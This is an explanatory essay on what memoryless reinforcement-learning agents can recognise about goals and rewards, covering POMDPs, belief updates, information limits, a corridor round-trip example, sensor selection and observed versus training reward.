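# What memoryless agents can learn about goals and rewards in reinforcement learning

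## Agents, observations and memory: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an action, its environment changes, and a number called the reward scores the result. A learning algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the agent so that it collects more reward in future.

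Many reinforcement learning agents are memoryless, meaning that they choose each action from their latest sensor reading alone and keep no record of earlier ones. Whether such an agent can tell that it has reached a goal or just earned a reward depends on what the reading contains and on what counts as memory. Most of the terms used to describe readings and memory have been stable since the 1990s.

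### States, rewards and policies

The *state* of the environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, takes the word from control theory. Once the current state and future actions are known, earlier states don't improve predictions of the future. This is called the Markov property. A photograph of a chessboard in mid-game shows most of the state, but not whether the king has already moved, which can determine whether castling is still legal.

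A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a problem in which the agent receives the state itself at every step. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy* π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in the same state.

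Many tasks fall into *episodes*: one game, or one trip through a maze, after which the environment resets to a starting state. Others run on without end. In either case the agent's task is to earn a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.729 to the return. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret this discounted sum as the expected total reward if the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

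The *value* of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy. Values at neighbouring steps constrain each other through the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is thus the reward expected now plus the discounted value of the next state. The value is zero once an episode has ended, because no further reward can come.

An agent in a finite MDP with discounted return and an unlimited horizon does not need memory to act optimally. There is always a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. Because of the Markov property, two agents that reach the same state by different routes face the same future, so the same action is best for both, and remembering the route would not help them choose. Kaelbling and colleagues note one exception for tasks with a fixed number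 of steps, where the best action in a state may depend on how many steps remain. Including the number of remaining steps in the state removes the exception.

### When the observation leaves something out

The guarantee no longer holds when the agent receives less information than the full state. The information it receives at a time step is its *observation*, and the standard model for this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). The first four parts form an ordinary MDP. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′. Other authors add the discount factor and the distribution of starting states, or let the observation depend only on the state, as Anderson and Montúfar (2026) do in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic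 Set in POMDPs*. They call a problem fully observable when each state always produces a single observation that no other state produces.

A standard teaching example involves a parent and a baby. This version comes from Baisero's university lecture *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*. The baby has two states, hungry and not hungry, and the parent can feed it or wait. The parent cannot observe hunger, only whether the baby cries. The baby cries with probability 0.8 when hungry and 0.1 when not hungry. Feeding always ends hunger. If the parent waits, a hungry baby stays hungry, and one that is not hungry becomes hungry with probability 0.1. (The lecture's transition table prints 0.2, but its worked results follow from 0.1.) Feeding adds a reward of −5, and each step of hunger adds −10.

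This definition does not require the observation to include the reward. The parent incurs the penalty of 10 without observing it; a parent who did observe it would know at once that the baby was hungry. The reward that a learning algorithm uses for training is separate from any reward that the policy observes while acting, even when both come from the same function R.

States that produce the same observation are *aliased*. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a row of four cells with the goal in the third. The goal looks different, but cells 1, 2 and 4 look identical, so an agent gets the same observation in cell 2, where it should move east, and in cell 4, where it should move west. With a noisy signal such as a cry, aliasing is a matter of degree, since either state can produce either observation, though not equally often.

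### Policies with and without memory

A *memoryless policy*, which some authors call reactive, gives action probabilities from the current observation alone, π(a | o). It has to treat the three blank cells in the row alike, and all cries in the nursery alike. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, and they call this "hardly a promising approach". They add that some randomness helps, because the robot then at least sometimes picks the action that suits its location.

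A *history-based policy* may also use earlier observations and actions. In its fullest form, it uses the whole history, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on up to the present observation. The history includes the agent's own actions because, as Baisero points out, they can change a part of the state that no observation shows. For example, a parent who remembers just feeding the baby has information about its hunger that neither crying nor silence would reveal.

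Whole histories grow without limit and almost never repeat, so practical agents keep a summary instead. The simplest summary is a window of the last few observations. Another option is a finite-state controller, which switches among a fixed number of internal memory values as observations arrive. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) treats memoryless policies as finite-state controllers with only one memory value. A *recurrent policy* uses a neural network with a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that the network recomputes at each step from their previous values and the new input. Training determines what these numbers encode.

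All of these fit the general form in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026), where a strategy updates its memory after each observation and then chooses an action based on the memory's current value. The memory can be very small. In an example from that paper, it holds the latest observation and one remembered number derived from a beacon reading, and the strategy uses the current position and that number to steer.

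Two kinds of agent are easy to misclassify. The first is a recurrent network, which takes in one time step at a time, as a memoryless network does. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) therefore assign both a context length of 1 in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, but the recurrent network's hidden state lets it use information from much earlier. The second is a policy that ignores past observations but changes with the time elapsed. Singh and colleagues exclude it from the memoryless class because the agent would have to remember how long it has been running. This objection no longer applies if the observation includes a clock, so whether a policy counts as memoryless depends on where one draws the line between the agent and its environment.

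### The belief

One summary of the history loses nothing that matters for action. The *belief*, written b, is the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the action led to a given state. The factor in front of it is the probability of the observation in that state, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

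Suppose the parent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the baby is hungry, waits one step and hears a cry. The predicted probability of hunger is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Multiplying by the chance of a cry in each case gives 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 for hunger and 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 against it, so the new belief in hunger is 0.44 / 0.485, or about 0.91. In Baisero's sequence the parent then feeds the baby, which brings the belief to 0, and waits through two quiet steps, which raise it to 0.03. The parent waits once more and hears another cry, but the belief is now only 0.54. If the baby had cried directly after the feed, the belief would have been 0, because feeding always ends hunger in this model. A memoryless parent who feeds at every cry would then lose 5 in reward by feeding a baby that is certainly not hungry.

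The agent can use the same arithmetic to tell apart the blank cells in the row of four. In Kaelbling and colleagues' example, each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and the agent starts with equal belief in cells 1, 2 and 4. After the agent moves east twice without seeing the goal, its belief in cell 4 has risen from 0.33 to 0.74. It has seen only blank cells, so it has to infer its position from the moves it made and the fact that the goal did not appear after them, and a memoryless policy has access to neither.

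The belief is enough for optimal action because the past affects the future only through the current state, and the belief already contains everything the history indicates about that state. This makes the belief a *sufficient statistic*. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation, so beliefs have the Markov property and can be treated as the states of a new, fully observed MDP. The optimal policy for this belief MDP depends only on the current belief, as the earlier guarantee suggests, and it is also optimal for the original POMDP.

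The single most probable state would be a poor substitute for the full belief state, because it doesn't include how uncertain the agent is. An agent that acts on it alone has no reason to stop and read a sign. In the belief MDP, the reward for an action is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by belief, so the agent may seem to earn reward merely for believing that it is somewhere good. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that this average is the true expected reward because the beliefs come from a correct model of the environment, so their answer depends on the agent having such a model.

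That condition is hard to meet in practice. Computing a belief requires knowing T and O, which an agent that learns by trial and error usually doesn't, and even two states yield a continuum of possible beliefs. Finding the best policy is harder still. An algorithm can do it in polynomial time for MDPs, but the problem is in general undecidable for POMDPs (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023, *Decision-making under uncertainty*). These difficulties motivate interest in recurrent policies, which learn their own summary of past observations, and in memoryless policies, which use no summary.

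### A learner that stores the past

Calling an agent memoryless describes its policy. The algorithm that trains the policy is another matter, and it always stores something. Take a simple learner that keeps a number H(o, a) for each pair of observation and action, and a policy that prefers actions with higher numbers. After an episode in which the agent took action a on observation o and went on to earn return G, the learner makes the change

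H(o, a) ← H(o, a) + α (G − Ḡ)(1 − π(a | o)),

where α is a small step size and Ḡ is the average return so far. Better-than-average episodes make the action more likely, and worse ones make it less likely. After thousands of episodes the numbers H, which are this policy's weights, are a condensed record of what paid. Many algorithms also keep a store of past steps, rewards included, and train on them repeatedly.

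A memoryless policy's weights can hold a good deal of information from training, but they don't record what happened a moment ago. For example, suppose a robot that has learned to escape from mazes observes only the walls around it. West was usually the right choice at T-junctions in training, and its weights now give west a probability of 0.9 and east 0.1. In a new maze, it goes west, meets a dead end and returns to the junction. The walls look the same as before, so the probabilities haven't changed. On average, the robot will enter the dead end nine more times before it tries east.

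The example assumes that the weights stay fixed during the episode. If the algorithm keeps updating them while the robot walks, the failure at the dead end gradually lowers the preference for west, so recent events affect the policy through these updates. The weights then act as a slow, coarse kind of memory, and the agent as a whole is no longer strictly memoryless.

Cherepanov and colleagues make a related distinction using terms from psychology. They call memory declarative when an agent uses facts from the current episode, such as an object's location, and procedural when it carries skills across episodes or environments, as a person remembers how to ride a bicycle. Training can give a memoryless policy skills, but the policy cannot recall a fact from earlier in the episode.

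This leaves three questions. The first is what an agent without memory can recognise while it acts, such as a goal, a reward or its own success. The second is which behaviour, values and reward functions a learning algorithm can arrive at when observations omit part of the state. The third is what changes when the policy has memory.

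## What it takes to recognise that a goal has been reached

An agent can recognise that it has reached its goal in three senses. In *behavioural* recognition, the agent acts differently after reaching the goal. In *informational* recognition, its input or internal state carries information about whether it has reached the goal. In *predictive* recognition, its estimate of its future return changes once it reaches the goal.

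An agent's input can carry the information that a goal has been reached without changing its actions, and its actions and predictions can each respond without the other. Suppose a delivery robot drives a fixed loop around a building, with a camera that shows its own tray. After the delivery, the camera shows an empty tray, so the robot's input carries the information, but the robot keeps driving the loop. If the robot also has a value estimate, that estimate may drop when the tray is empty while the route stays the same. Many policies produce actions but no value estimates, and such a policy could send the robot home whenever the tray is empty without predicting anything. Recognition in actions or predictions requires informational recognition, because neither can depend on whether the delivery has been made unless something that feeds into them does.

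A memoryless agent can often tell whether it is at the goal now, but not whether it reached the goal at an earlier step.

### The limit set by the current observation

Let D be 1 if the agent has already reached the goal and 0 if it hasn't, let O be its current observation, and let A be its next action. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about X, in bits, from learning Y. It is 0 when X and Y are independent, and 1 when X has two equally likely values and Y determines which one it takes.

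A memoryless policy draws A from π(a | O), so D can affect A only by way of O. In symbols, I(D; A | O) = 0. There are two ways to break up the information that O and A jointly carry about D:

I(D; O, A) = I(D; O) + I(D; A | O) = I(D; O)

I(D; O, A) = I(D; A) + I(D; O | A) ≥ I(D; A)

The action A of a memoryless policy carries no more information about whether the agent has reached the goal (D) than the current observation O does. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, written I(D; A) ≤ I(D; O).

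The argument applies to anything the policy computes from O, including the inner layers of a neural network and any value estimate, so the limit covers all three senses of recognition. The training method and the size of the network make no difference. *Chronos* (2026), which presents a robot controller that uses its full history, makes the practical point that a larger vision-language model does not by itself recover the relevant event once it is out of view. The argument assumes that the weights stay fixed during the episode. For a history-based policy, the same inequality holds with the whole history in place of O.

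The quantity I(D; O) depends on both the sensor and the policy, because the policy affects where the agent spends its time before and after reaching the goal.

### Distinctive, marked, unmarked and terminal goals

A goal may look different from everything else in the environment, as the third cell does in the row of four described earlier. A memoryless agent can then recognise the goal from its input while it is there, and training can teach it a particular action for that input, such as staying put. One step later, the agent is in a blank cell again and can't tell whether it has visited the goal, because that cell looks the same either way.

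This problem goes away if reaching the goal leaves a visible mark. If it puts a key in an inventory that the agent sees at every step, then O determines D, and a memoryless policy can act on the event long afterwards. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalise such marks as *artifacts*, which are observations that guarantee that some other particular observation occurred earlier. For example, a reader folds the corner of a page before closing the book. The reader sees a folded corner only after having seen that page unfolded, so the fold stands in for a memory of where the reading stopped. They prove that any history containing an artifact can be shortened by one observation without losing information about the next observation.

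Martin and colleagues tested whether such marks save memory in practice. Agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal, with or without a visible path on the floor. A linear learner with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more total reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. That path was there from the start, so it was more like a signpost than a record of what the agent had done. In a further experiment, the path formed during the interaction, which is closer to a mark left by reaching a goal. Martin and colleagues report evidence of the same saving in that experiment.

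A visible change is not always enough to show that a goal has been reached. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) describes a task in which a robot must press four buttons in the order of their initial colours. Each press changes a button to its next colour, but two buttons may then show the same colour, and identical camera frames can come from different stages of the task.

If a goal is unmarked, the scene looks the same before and after the agent reaches it. In a companion task in the same paper, the lights never change, so a single frame gives no information about progress. *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) gives an everyday example of a robot that may need to remember whether it has already poured liquid into a container.

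Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FM-VLA*, measured the effect on a two-armed robot. In one task, the robot had to press a button one, two or three times, as instructed, and then stop. The button barely moves, so the cameras show almost no difference after a press, although a force sensor in the wrist registers a sharp spike. In another task, the robot had to wipe a bowl a given number of times. The policies learned from human demonstrations and not from reward, but the limit above applies to them all the same. Each policy had 18 attempts at each task, with the following numbers of successes:

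| What the policy could use | Button | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Current input only | 2 | 0 |
| Short window of recent force readings | 2 | 1 |
| Past camera images | 6 | 9 |
| Full force history and the last second of arm motion | 13 | 14 |

Eighteen attempts is a small sample, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large to be due to chance. The third row shows that memory alone is not enough, since a policy gains little from storing past images if they never showed the event clearly.

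### Goals that end the episode

A *terminal goal* ends the episode as soon as the agent reaches it. The grid experiments had a terminal goal, where the agent received a reward of 1 before the environment returned it to the start. The platform game CoinRun, discussed later in connection with reward-seeking, also has a terminal goal.

If reaching the goal ends the episode, training never requires the policy to recognise success, because the policy doesn't have to act on any input afterwards. The simple learner described earlier changes H(o, a) only for observations on which the agent acted, and the agent takes no actions after the episode ends. An algorithm that learns values does use the end of the episode, because it sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. But the environment signals the end to the learning algorithm, and the policy doesn't need that signal.

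Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022) make the same point with a proof in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*. They consider problems in which reward counts only until the first visit to a goal state, and goal states may look like other states. They replace each goal state with a copy that has a new observation identifying it as a goal. The only action available in the copy leads back to it and earns no reward. Every policy for the old problem corresponds to a policy for the new one with the same expected reward. Several old policies may correspond to the same new one, but they differ only in what they do after reaching a goal. Reward no longer counts at that point, so making the goal visible does not change the expected reward that policies can achieve.

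A value estimate can rise as the agent approaches the goal, even if training episodes end there. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the value is 1 when one step remains, 0.9 when two remain and 0.81 when three remain. An agent that learns these values predicts success but never has to represent that it has already succeeded. If someone later runs the policy in an environment that doesn't stop at the goal, its behaviour there depends on how its weights generalise from other observations, because training didn't directly constrain it.

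The button task also ends in success, but the robot itself has to stop, so it must act on the fact that it has finished.

### A corridor with a return trip

In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how much worse an agent does when it fails to recognise a goal. The agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered from 0 to N, and has to visit cell N and come back. It moves one cell left or right per step and sees only the number of its current cell. Cell N is a distinctive goal but not a terminal one. Success on returning to cell 0 depends on an earlier event, the visit to cell N, as with the rewards discussed in a later section.

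An agent with one bit of memory can solve the task perfectly. It moves right while the bit is off, turns the bit on when it reaches cell N, then moves left, finishing in 2N steps.

Without memory, the agent must use the same rule in cell 5 on the way out and on the way back. If N is at least 2, a deterministic policy fails because it always leaves a middle cell in the same direction, so it can't make both journeys. The agent therefore has to randomise. It should go right in cell 0, left in cell N, and right with some probability pᵢ in each cell i between them. The best choice is pᵢ = 1/2 for every middle cell, which gives an expected round trip of 2N² steps.

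To prove this, give the link between cells i − 1 and i a weight cᵢ, starting with c₁ = 1 and choosing the rest so that cᵢ₊₁ / cᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The agent then leaves each middle cell by its two links in proportion to their weights. For a random walk of this kind, the *commute-time identity* gives the expected number of steps from one end to the other and back:

T = 2 (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)(1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + … + 1/c_N)

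On a line, the identity follows from counting crossings. The trip begins and ends in cell 0, so the agent crosses each link equally often in both directions. For each middle cell i, the expected numbers of exits to the right and left are in the ratio cᵢ₊₁ to cᵢ, so the expected number of crossings of each link is proportional to its weight. By the standard gambler's-ruin result, each time the agent leaves cell 0, it reaches cell N before returning with probability 1/(c₁R), where R is the second bracket. It therefore leaves cell 0 an average of c₁R times, and crosses link i an average of cᵢR times in each direction. Summing over both directions and all links gives T.

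The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that (Σxᵢ²)(Σyᵢ²) ≥ (Σxᵢyᵢ)². With xᵢ = √cᵢ and yᵢ = 1/√cᵢ, every product xᵢyᵢ is 1, so the two brackets multiply to at least N² and

T ≥ 2N².

Equality holds only when all the weights are equal, which means pᵢ = 1/2 in every middle cell. A policy with a probability of exactly 0 or 1 in any middle cell does worse still, because it makes one of the two journeys impossible.

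For N = 2, the best memoryless policy takes 8 steps on average, compared with 4 for a policy with one bit of memory. For N = 10, the averages are 200 and 20 steps. Making moves towards the goal more likely doesn't help. For N = 2, a policy that goes right in the middle cell with probability 0.9 takes 2.2 steps on average to reach the goal, but 20 to return.

The corridor also illustrates the information limit. When N = 2, half of either agent's decisions over a long record of many trips come before the visit to the far end and half come after it, so D has one bit of entropy for a decision picked at random. The cell number determines D in the two end cells, but in the middle cell, where half of the decisions fall, both values of D are equally likely. I(D; O) is therefore 0.5 bits. The actions of the best memoryless policy carry only 0.19 bits about D, well within the limit. The agent with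 memory always goes right before the visit and left after it, so its actions carry the full bit. It can exceed the 0.5 bits in its current observation only because it has stored information.

In longer corridors, the three senses of recognition do not coincide. Under the best memoryless policy, a fraction i/N of the visits to cell i come after the agent has been to the far end. An agent in cell 7 of 10 has therefore already reached the goal with probability 0.7. The policy makes no use of this information, and the agent chooses its move by a fair coin toss, as in every other middle cell. Predictions based on the cell number alone also fail to distinguish the two cases. In cell 5, an average of 175 steps remain if the agent has not yet reached the goal and 75 if it has, but the estimate must be the same for both, and the average is 125.

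A visible mark that the agent has reached cell N removes the difficulty. If a lamp comes on when the agent arrives and stays on, visible from every cell in the corridor, a memoryless policy can go right while the lamp is off and left while it is on, finishing in 2N steps. Showing the policy its reward on arrival would not be enough, because that input would be gone one step later. The agent's location can also serve as a mark. In a corridor with two lanes, the agent could go out along one and return along the other, so its lane would show which half of the trip it was on.

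### Reaching a goal and knowing that one has reached it

Planning researchers faced the same distinction when defining the end of a plan. In a *goal-POMDP*, a set of goal states replaces the reward function, each action usually has a cost, and the planner looks for a policy that reaches a goal state at low cost or with high probability. The plan can end as soon as the environment reaches a goal state, or only once the agent is certain that it has.

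*Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) ends execution when the agent is certain it has reached a goal, meaning that its belief puts a total probability of 1 on goal states. The best policy minimises the expected number of steps before that happens. *Lazy Heuristic Search for Solving POMDPs with Expensive-to-Compute Belief Transitions* (2025) likewise turns the task of reaching a goal state into one of reaching a *goal belief*, which gives no probability to any state outside the goal set.

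A plan that ends when the agent reaches the goal can be much shorter than one that ends when the agent is certain it has. Suppose an agent that observes nothing is in one of three cells in a row, with the goal at the left end. If moves always succeed and a wall stops the agent at the end, two moves to the left bring it to the goal from any cell, and an agent that can count to two then knows it is there. A memoryless agent that always moves left arrives just as quickly but can't tell that it has, because its input doesn't change. If each move instead fails with probability 0.1, the agent still reaches the goal from the right-hand cell in about 2.2 steps on average. However, its belief that it is at the goal approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so a plan that requires certainty never ends.

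Many formulations require goal states to be observable, both because this makes the two definitions agree and because it is mathematically convenient. A planner that works with beliefs should assign zero further cost to a belief once the goal is reached, but a belief that mixes goal states with other states leaves open whether the goal has been reached. No such mixtures arise if goal states have observations of their own. Bork and colleagues adopt the assumption for simplicity and justify it with the construction described above. *Quantum POMDPs* (2014) assumes a goal that the agent cannot leave and always knows it has reached, which turns the belief problem into an ordinary, fully observed goal problem.

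A memoryless agent has no belief built up from its history, so it can be certain that it has reached the goal only if every state that could have produced its current observation is a goal state. Assuming that the agent can recognise the goal is harmless only when reaching the goal ends the task. In the corridor, letting the agent see at every step whether it has visited the far end reduces the expected length of the trip from 2N² steps to 2N.

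By the 1980s, robotics researchers had separated the problem of reaching a goal from the problem of recognising that it has been reached. Erdmann (1984), in *On Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, computes *backprojections*, the regions from which a given motion is guaranteed to reach a desired position despite errors in control. He notes that whatever carries out the plan must also recognise that the motion has succeeded, and that imperfect sensors sometimes make this impossible. A textbook passage, *Backprojections*, calls the two problems *reachability* and *recognizability*. Its example resembles putting a peg in a hole. The robot pushes downwards, and if there is no friction, a peg that touches a side wall slides down until it reaches the goal. The robot doesn't need to track the peg's exact position while this happens.

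An agent needs to recognise that it has reached a goal when it must do something else afterwards. LaValle (2020), in *Preimages*, describes plans made of several motions, each with its own subgoal. The robot must detect that it has achieved each subgoal so that it can stop that motion and begin the next. The test for stopping may use the history of sensor readings and motions, and *Planning with motion commands* gives this dependence on history as a reason why such planning is difficult. Erdmann's thesis compares stopping tests with different resources, including one that has neither history nor a sense of time. A memoryless policy that must decide for itself when to stop has the same limitations. Erdmann (1986), in *Using Backprojections for Fine Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, suggests dividing the goal into parts that the robot can recognise and planning backwards from those.

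### Which sensors an agent needs

If observations limit what an agent can do, a designer may ask which ones are worth providing. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) call this the *optimal observability problem* in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*. Given an MDP, a budget B and a threshold τ, they ask whether at most B different observations can be assigned to the states so that the expected cost stays at or below τ. In their examples, each step costs 1. Goal states always have their own observation, which doesn't count towards the budget.

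The first example is a three-by-three grid whose goal is in the bottom right corner. The agent starts in one of the other eight cells at random. If it could see its exact position, it would need 2.25 steps on average. With one sensor in each of the two cells above the goal, it can match this average by going right when it senses nothing and down when it senses something. With sensors in the middle and right-hand cells of the top row instead, the best average is 2.75 steps.

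A second example shows the difference between knowing the distance to the goal and knowing the way there. Five cells form a line with the goal in the middle, the agent starts in one of the other four, and each move succeeds with probability 1/2. An agent that sees its position needs 3 steps on average. (The paper prints 4, but its formula averages over the four starting cells and gives 3.) If the agent sees only its distance from the goal, the cells on either side of the goal look the same but require opposite moves, so an agent with a deterministic memoryless policy may never reach the goal. Choosing left or right with equal probability takes 10 steps on average, and no other memoryless policy does better. With memory, the average falls to about 4.74, because the agent can try a direction and check whether the distance changes.

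A memoryless agent can do much better with the same number of observations if one covers both cells to the left of the goal and the other covers both cells to the right. It then matches the 3 steps of an agent that sees everything. It can no longer tell how far away the goal is, but it only needs to know which direction to move.

Konsta and colleagues derive a general rule from this. The fewest observations a deterministic memoryless agent needs to match an optimal policy for the fully observed problem is the fewest different actions that any optimal deterministic policy for that problem uses. The observations need only show which action to take.

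The problem of finding the best sensors is undecidable if the agent may use unlimited memory and NP-complete for deterministic memoryless policies. For memoryless policies that may randomise, it is decidable using an amount of computer memory that grows polynomially with problem size. For deterministic memoryless policies, a general-purpose constraint solver handled lines of up to 377 cells within the 15-minute limit, while trying every possibility worked only up to 9 cells. Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, have since increased the size of solvable problems by three orders of magnitude and the solving speed by five orders of magnitude.

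In these examples, the agent gains nothing from the free observation that marks goal states. No steps count after the agent reaches the goal, and it has no further decision to make, so a designer could leave the goal unmarked without making the agent take longer. A sensor for success is worth adding when the agent has to do something afterwards. In the corridor, the optimal policy uses only two actions, right before the visit to the far end and left after it, so by the rule above two observations are enough. An agent that sees only whether the lamp is on completes the trip in 2N steps, while an agent that sees only its exact position needs 2N² steps.

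## Reward as a training signal and reward as an observation

In most reinforcement learning systems, the policy never receives the reward, so it can't use a reward on arrival to detect success. The environment sends this *training reward* to the learning algorithm, which uses it to change the policy's weights. Some designers also include the reward in the policy's input while it acts, which makes it an *observed reward*. An observed reward can change the policy's next action without the slower process of updating its weights.

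### How reward changes the weights

Many learning algorithms follow the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected return fastest. Let θ stand for the weights of a memoryless policy π(a | o), and let τ stand for one complete episode, including every state, observation, action and reward. The expected return is an average over all possible episodes:

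J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

Here P(τ) is the probability of the episode and G(τ) is its return. P(τ) is the product of the environment's probabilities, such as those of each transition and observation, and the probabilities π(aₜ | oₜ) of the actions the agent took.

To find the gradient, we use the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. This leaves

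∇J(θ) = E[ G(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) ].

A learner can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing T, O or R. It runs an episode, adds up the rewards and makes the change

θ ← θ + α (G − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ),

where b is a baseline such as the average return so far. Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't alter the average update, because the action probabilities always sum to 1, but it can make single updates less erratic.

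The reward enters this formula only through the return G. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) is the direction of weight change that makes the chosen action more likely on that observation, and the learner can compute it without the reward. G then determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

The simple learner described earlier is a case of this rule. If the policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^H(o, a), the derivative of log π(a | o) with respect to H(o, a) is 1 − π(a | o), which is the factor in that learner's update. The full rule also lowers H for the actions the agent did not take. Suppose α is 0.1 and there are two actions, each with H = 0 and therefore probability 0.5. The agent takes one action once and earns a return 10 above the baseline. That action's H rises to 0.5, the other's falls to −0.5, and the probability of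 taking the first action again becomes 0.73. A return 1 above the baseline would have raised the probability to 0.52, and a return 10 below would have cut it to 0.27.

Developers train large language models in the same way. *Context Language Models* (2026) concerns models that edit the text they have in view. Its algorithm samples a group of complete attempts at one task and scores each by its outcome. It then turns the scores into an *advantage*, which measures how an attempt compares with the rest of its group and replaces G − b. Every action in an attempt gets credit or blame from the same outcome. This provides weak guidance because a successful attempt can contain wasteful edits and a failed one can contain useful ones.

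This procedure doesn't require the policy to receive the reward as input. If the weights stay fixed during the episode, a reward at step 3 can't affect the action at step 4 unless the observation at step 4 depends on that reward. The information limit from the previous section applies with the last reward R in place of D. Since I(R; A | O) = 0, the action carries no more information about the reward than the observation does.

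After training, an engineer can delete the reward function and the policy will act exactly as before. It will also act as before if the reward moves. Suppose lever A always paid during training and lever B pays now. A memoryless policy that learned to pull A, and that sees only the levers, will keep pulling A however long it goes unpaid. Its weights reflect which lever used to pay, but nothing in its input shows that the payments have stopped. (Whether such a policy comes to pursue reward itself is a separate question for a later section.)

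### What an observed reward is worth

A small example shows how much an agent can gain by observing its reward. There are two arms, A and B, and each episode consists of ten pulls. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. At the start of each episode, a fair coin decides which arm pays. The arms look the same in every episode, so the agent can only find the paying arm by trying one. The best expected totals depend on what the policy can use:

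| What the policy can use | Expected total from ten pulls |
|---|---|
| Neither memory nor observed reward | 5 |
| Memory of its own actions only | 5 |
| The last reward only | 7.5 |
| The last action and the last reward | 9.5 |

With neither memory nor observed reward, the policy pulls A with some fixed probability p. Each pull yields an average reward of ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for any p, so the average total is 5. Training can't improve on this, even though the learning algorithm receives every reward and applies the formula correctly. Updates push p up in episodes where A gives the reward and down in episodes where B gives it. The average gradient is zero because every value of p has the same expected total.

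Memory of past actions doesn't help either. The agent could alternate between the arms, which guarantees a total reward of 5, or pull one arm throughout, which earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its past pulls are unrelated to the coin toss, so every plan averages 5.

Now suppose the policy's input includes the last reward but not the last action. One rule is to pull A on the first turn and after any reward, and to pull B after no reward. If A is the arm that gives rewards, the agent pulls it every time and earns 10. If B is, the agent gets nothing from its first pull, switches to B and is rewarded, then returns to A because of that reward. It keeps alternating and earns 5, so the average over the two cases is 7.5. No other rule that uses only the last reward has a higher average, even if it chooses randomly, because the input shows whether the last pull was rewarded but not which arm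 was pulled.

With both the last action and the last reward, the agent can stay with an arm that gave a reward and leave one that didn't. The first pull has to be a guess, so the agent earns 0.5 on average from it, and then 1 from each of the other nine. The total of 9.5 is the most an agent could average even with a full record of the episode.

As with the clock discussed earlier, the last two policies count as memoryless if the environment includes these values in the current observation.

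In the 9.5 policy, training reward and observed reward have different functions. The policy gradient can use the returns from many episodes to strengthen the tendency to stay with an arm after a reward and switch after no reward. The weights store this same rule for every episode, while the observed reward indicates which arm to favour in the current one. Because the policy uses the observed reward only as information, a lamp that lit up whenever an arm gave a reward could replace it.

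To test whether a trained policy uses its observed reward, an engineer can leave the arms unchanged but reverse the displayed reward, showing 0 for a payment and 1 for no payment. The 9.5 policy then abandons the good arm and stays with the bad one. It earns 1 if its first guess is right and 0 if wrong, so its average total falls to 0.5. A policy that never observes its reward would be unaffected and still average 5. Researchers have since run the same kind of test on language models and got a very different result.

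### Whether reward belongs in the observation

The two versions of the task have the same arms and rewards, but the best score is 9.5 when the agent observes its reward and 5 when it doesn't. Researchers disagree about which version an agent should face.

In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato (2021) argue against making reward observable by default. They study models that describe a system by the probabilities of future observations, without hidden states. Some earlier researchers had fitted reward into such models by adding it to the agent's observable history. Baisero and Amato object that a reward is "a construct meant to rank agent behaviors" and not part of the environment in the way that states and observations are.

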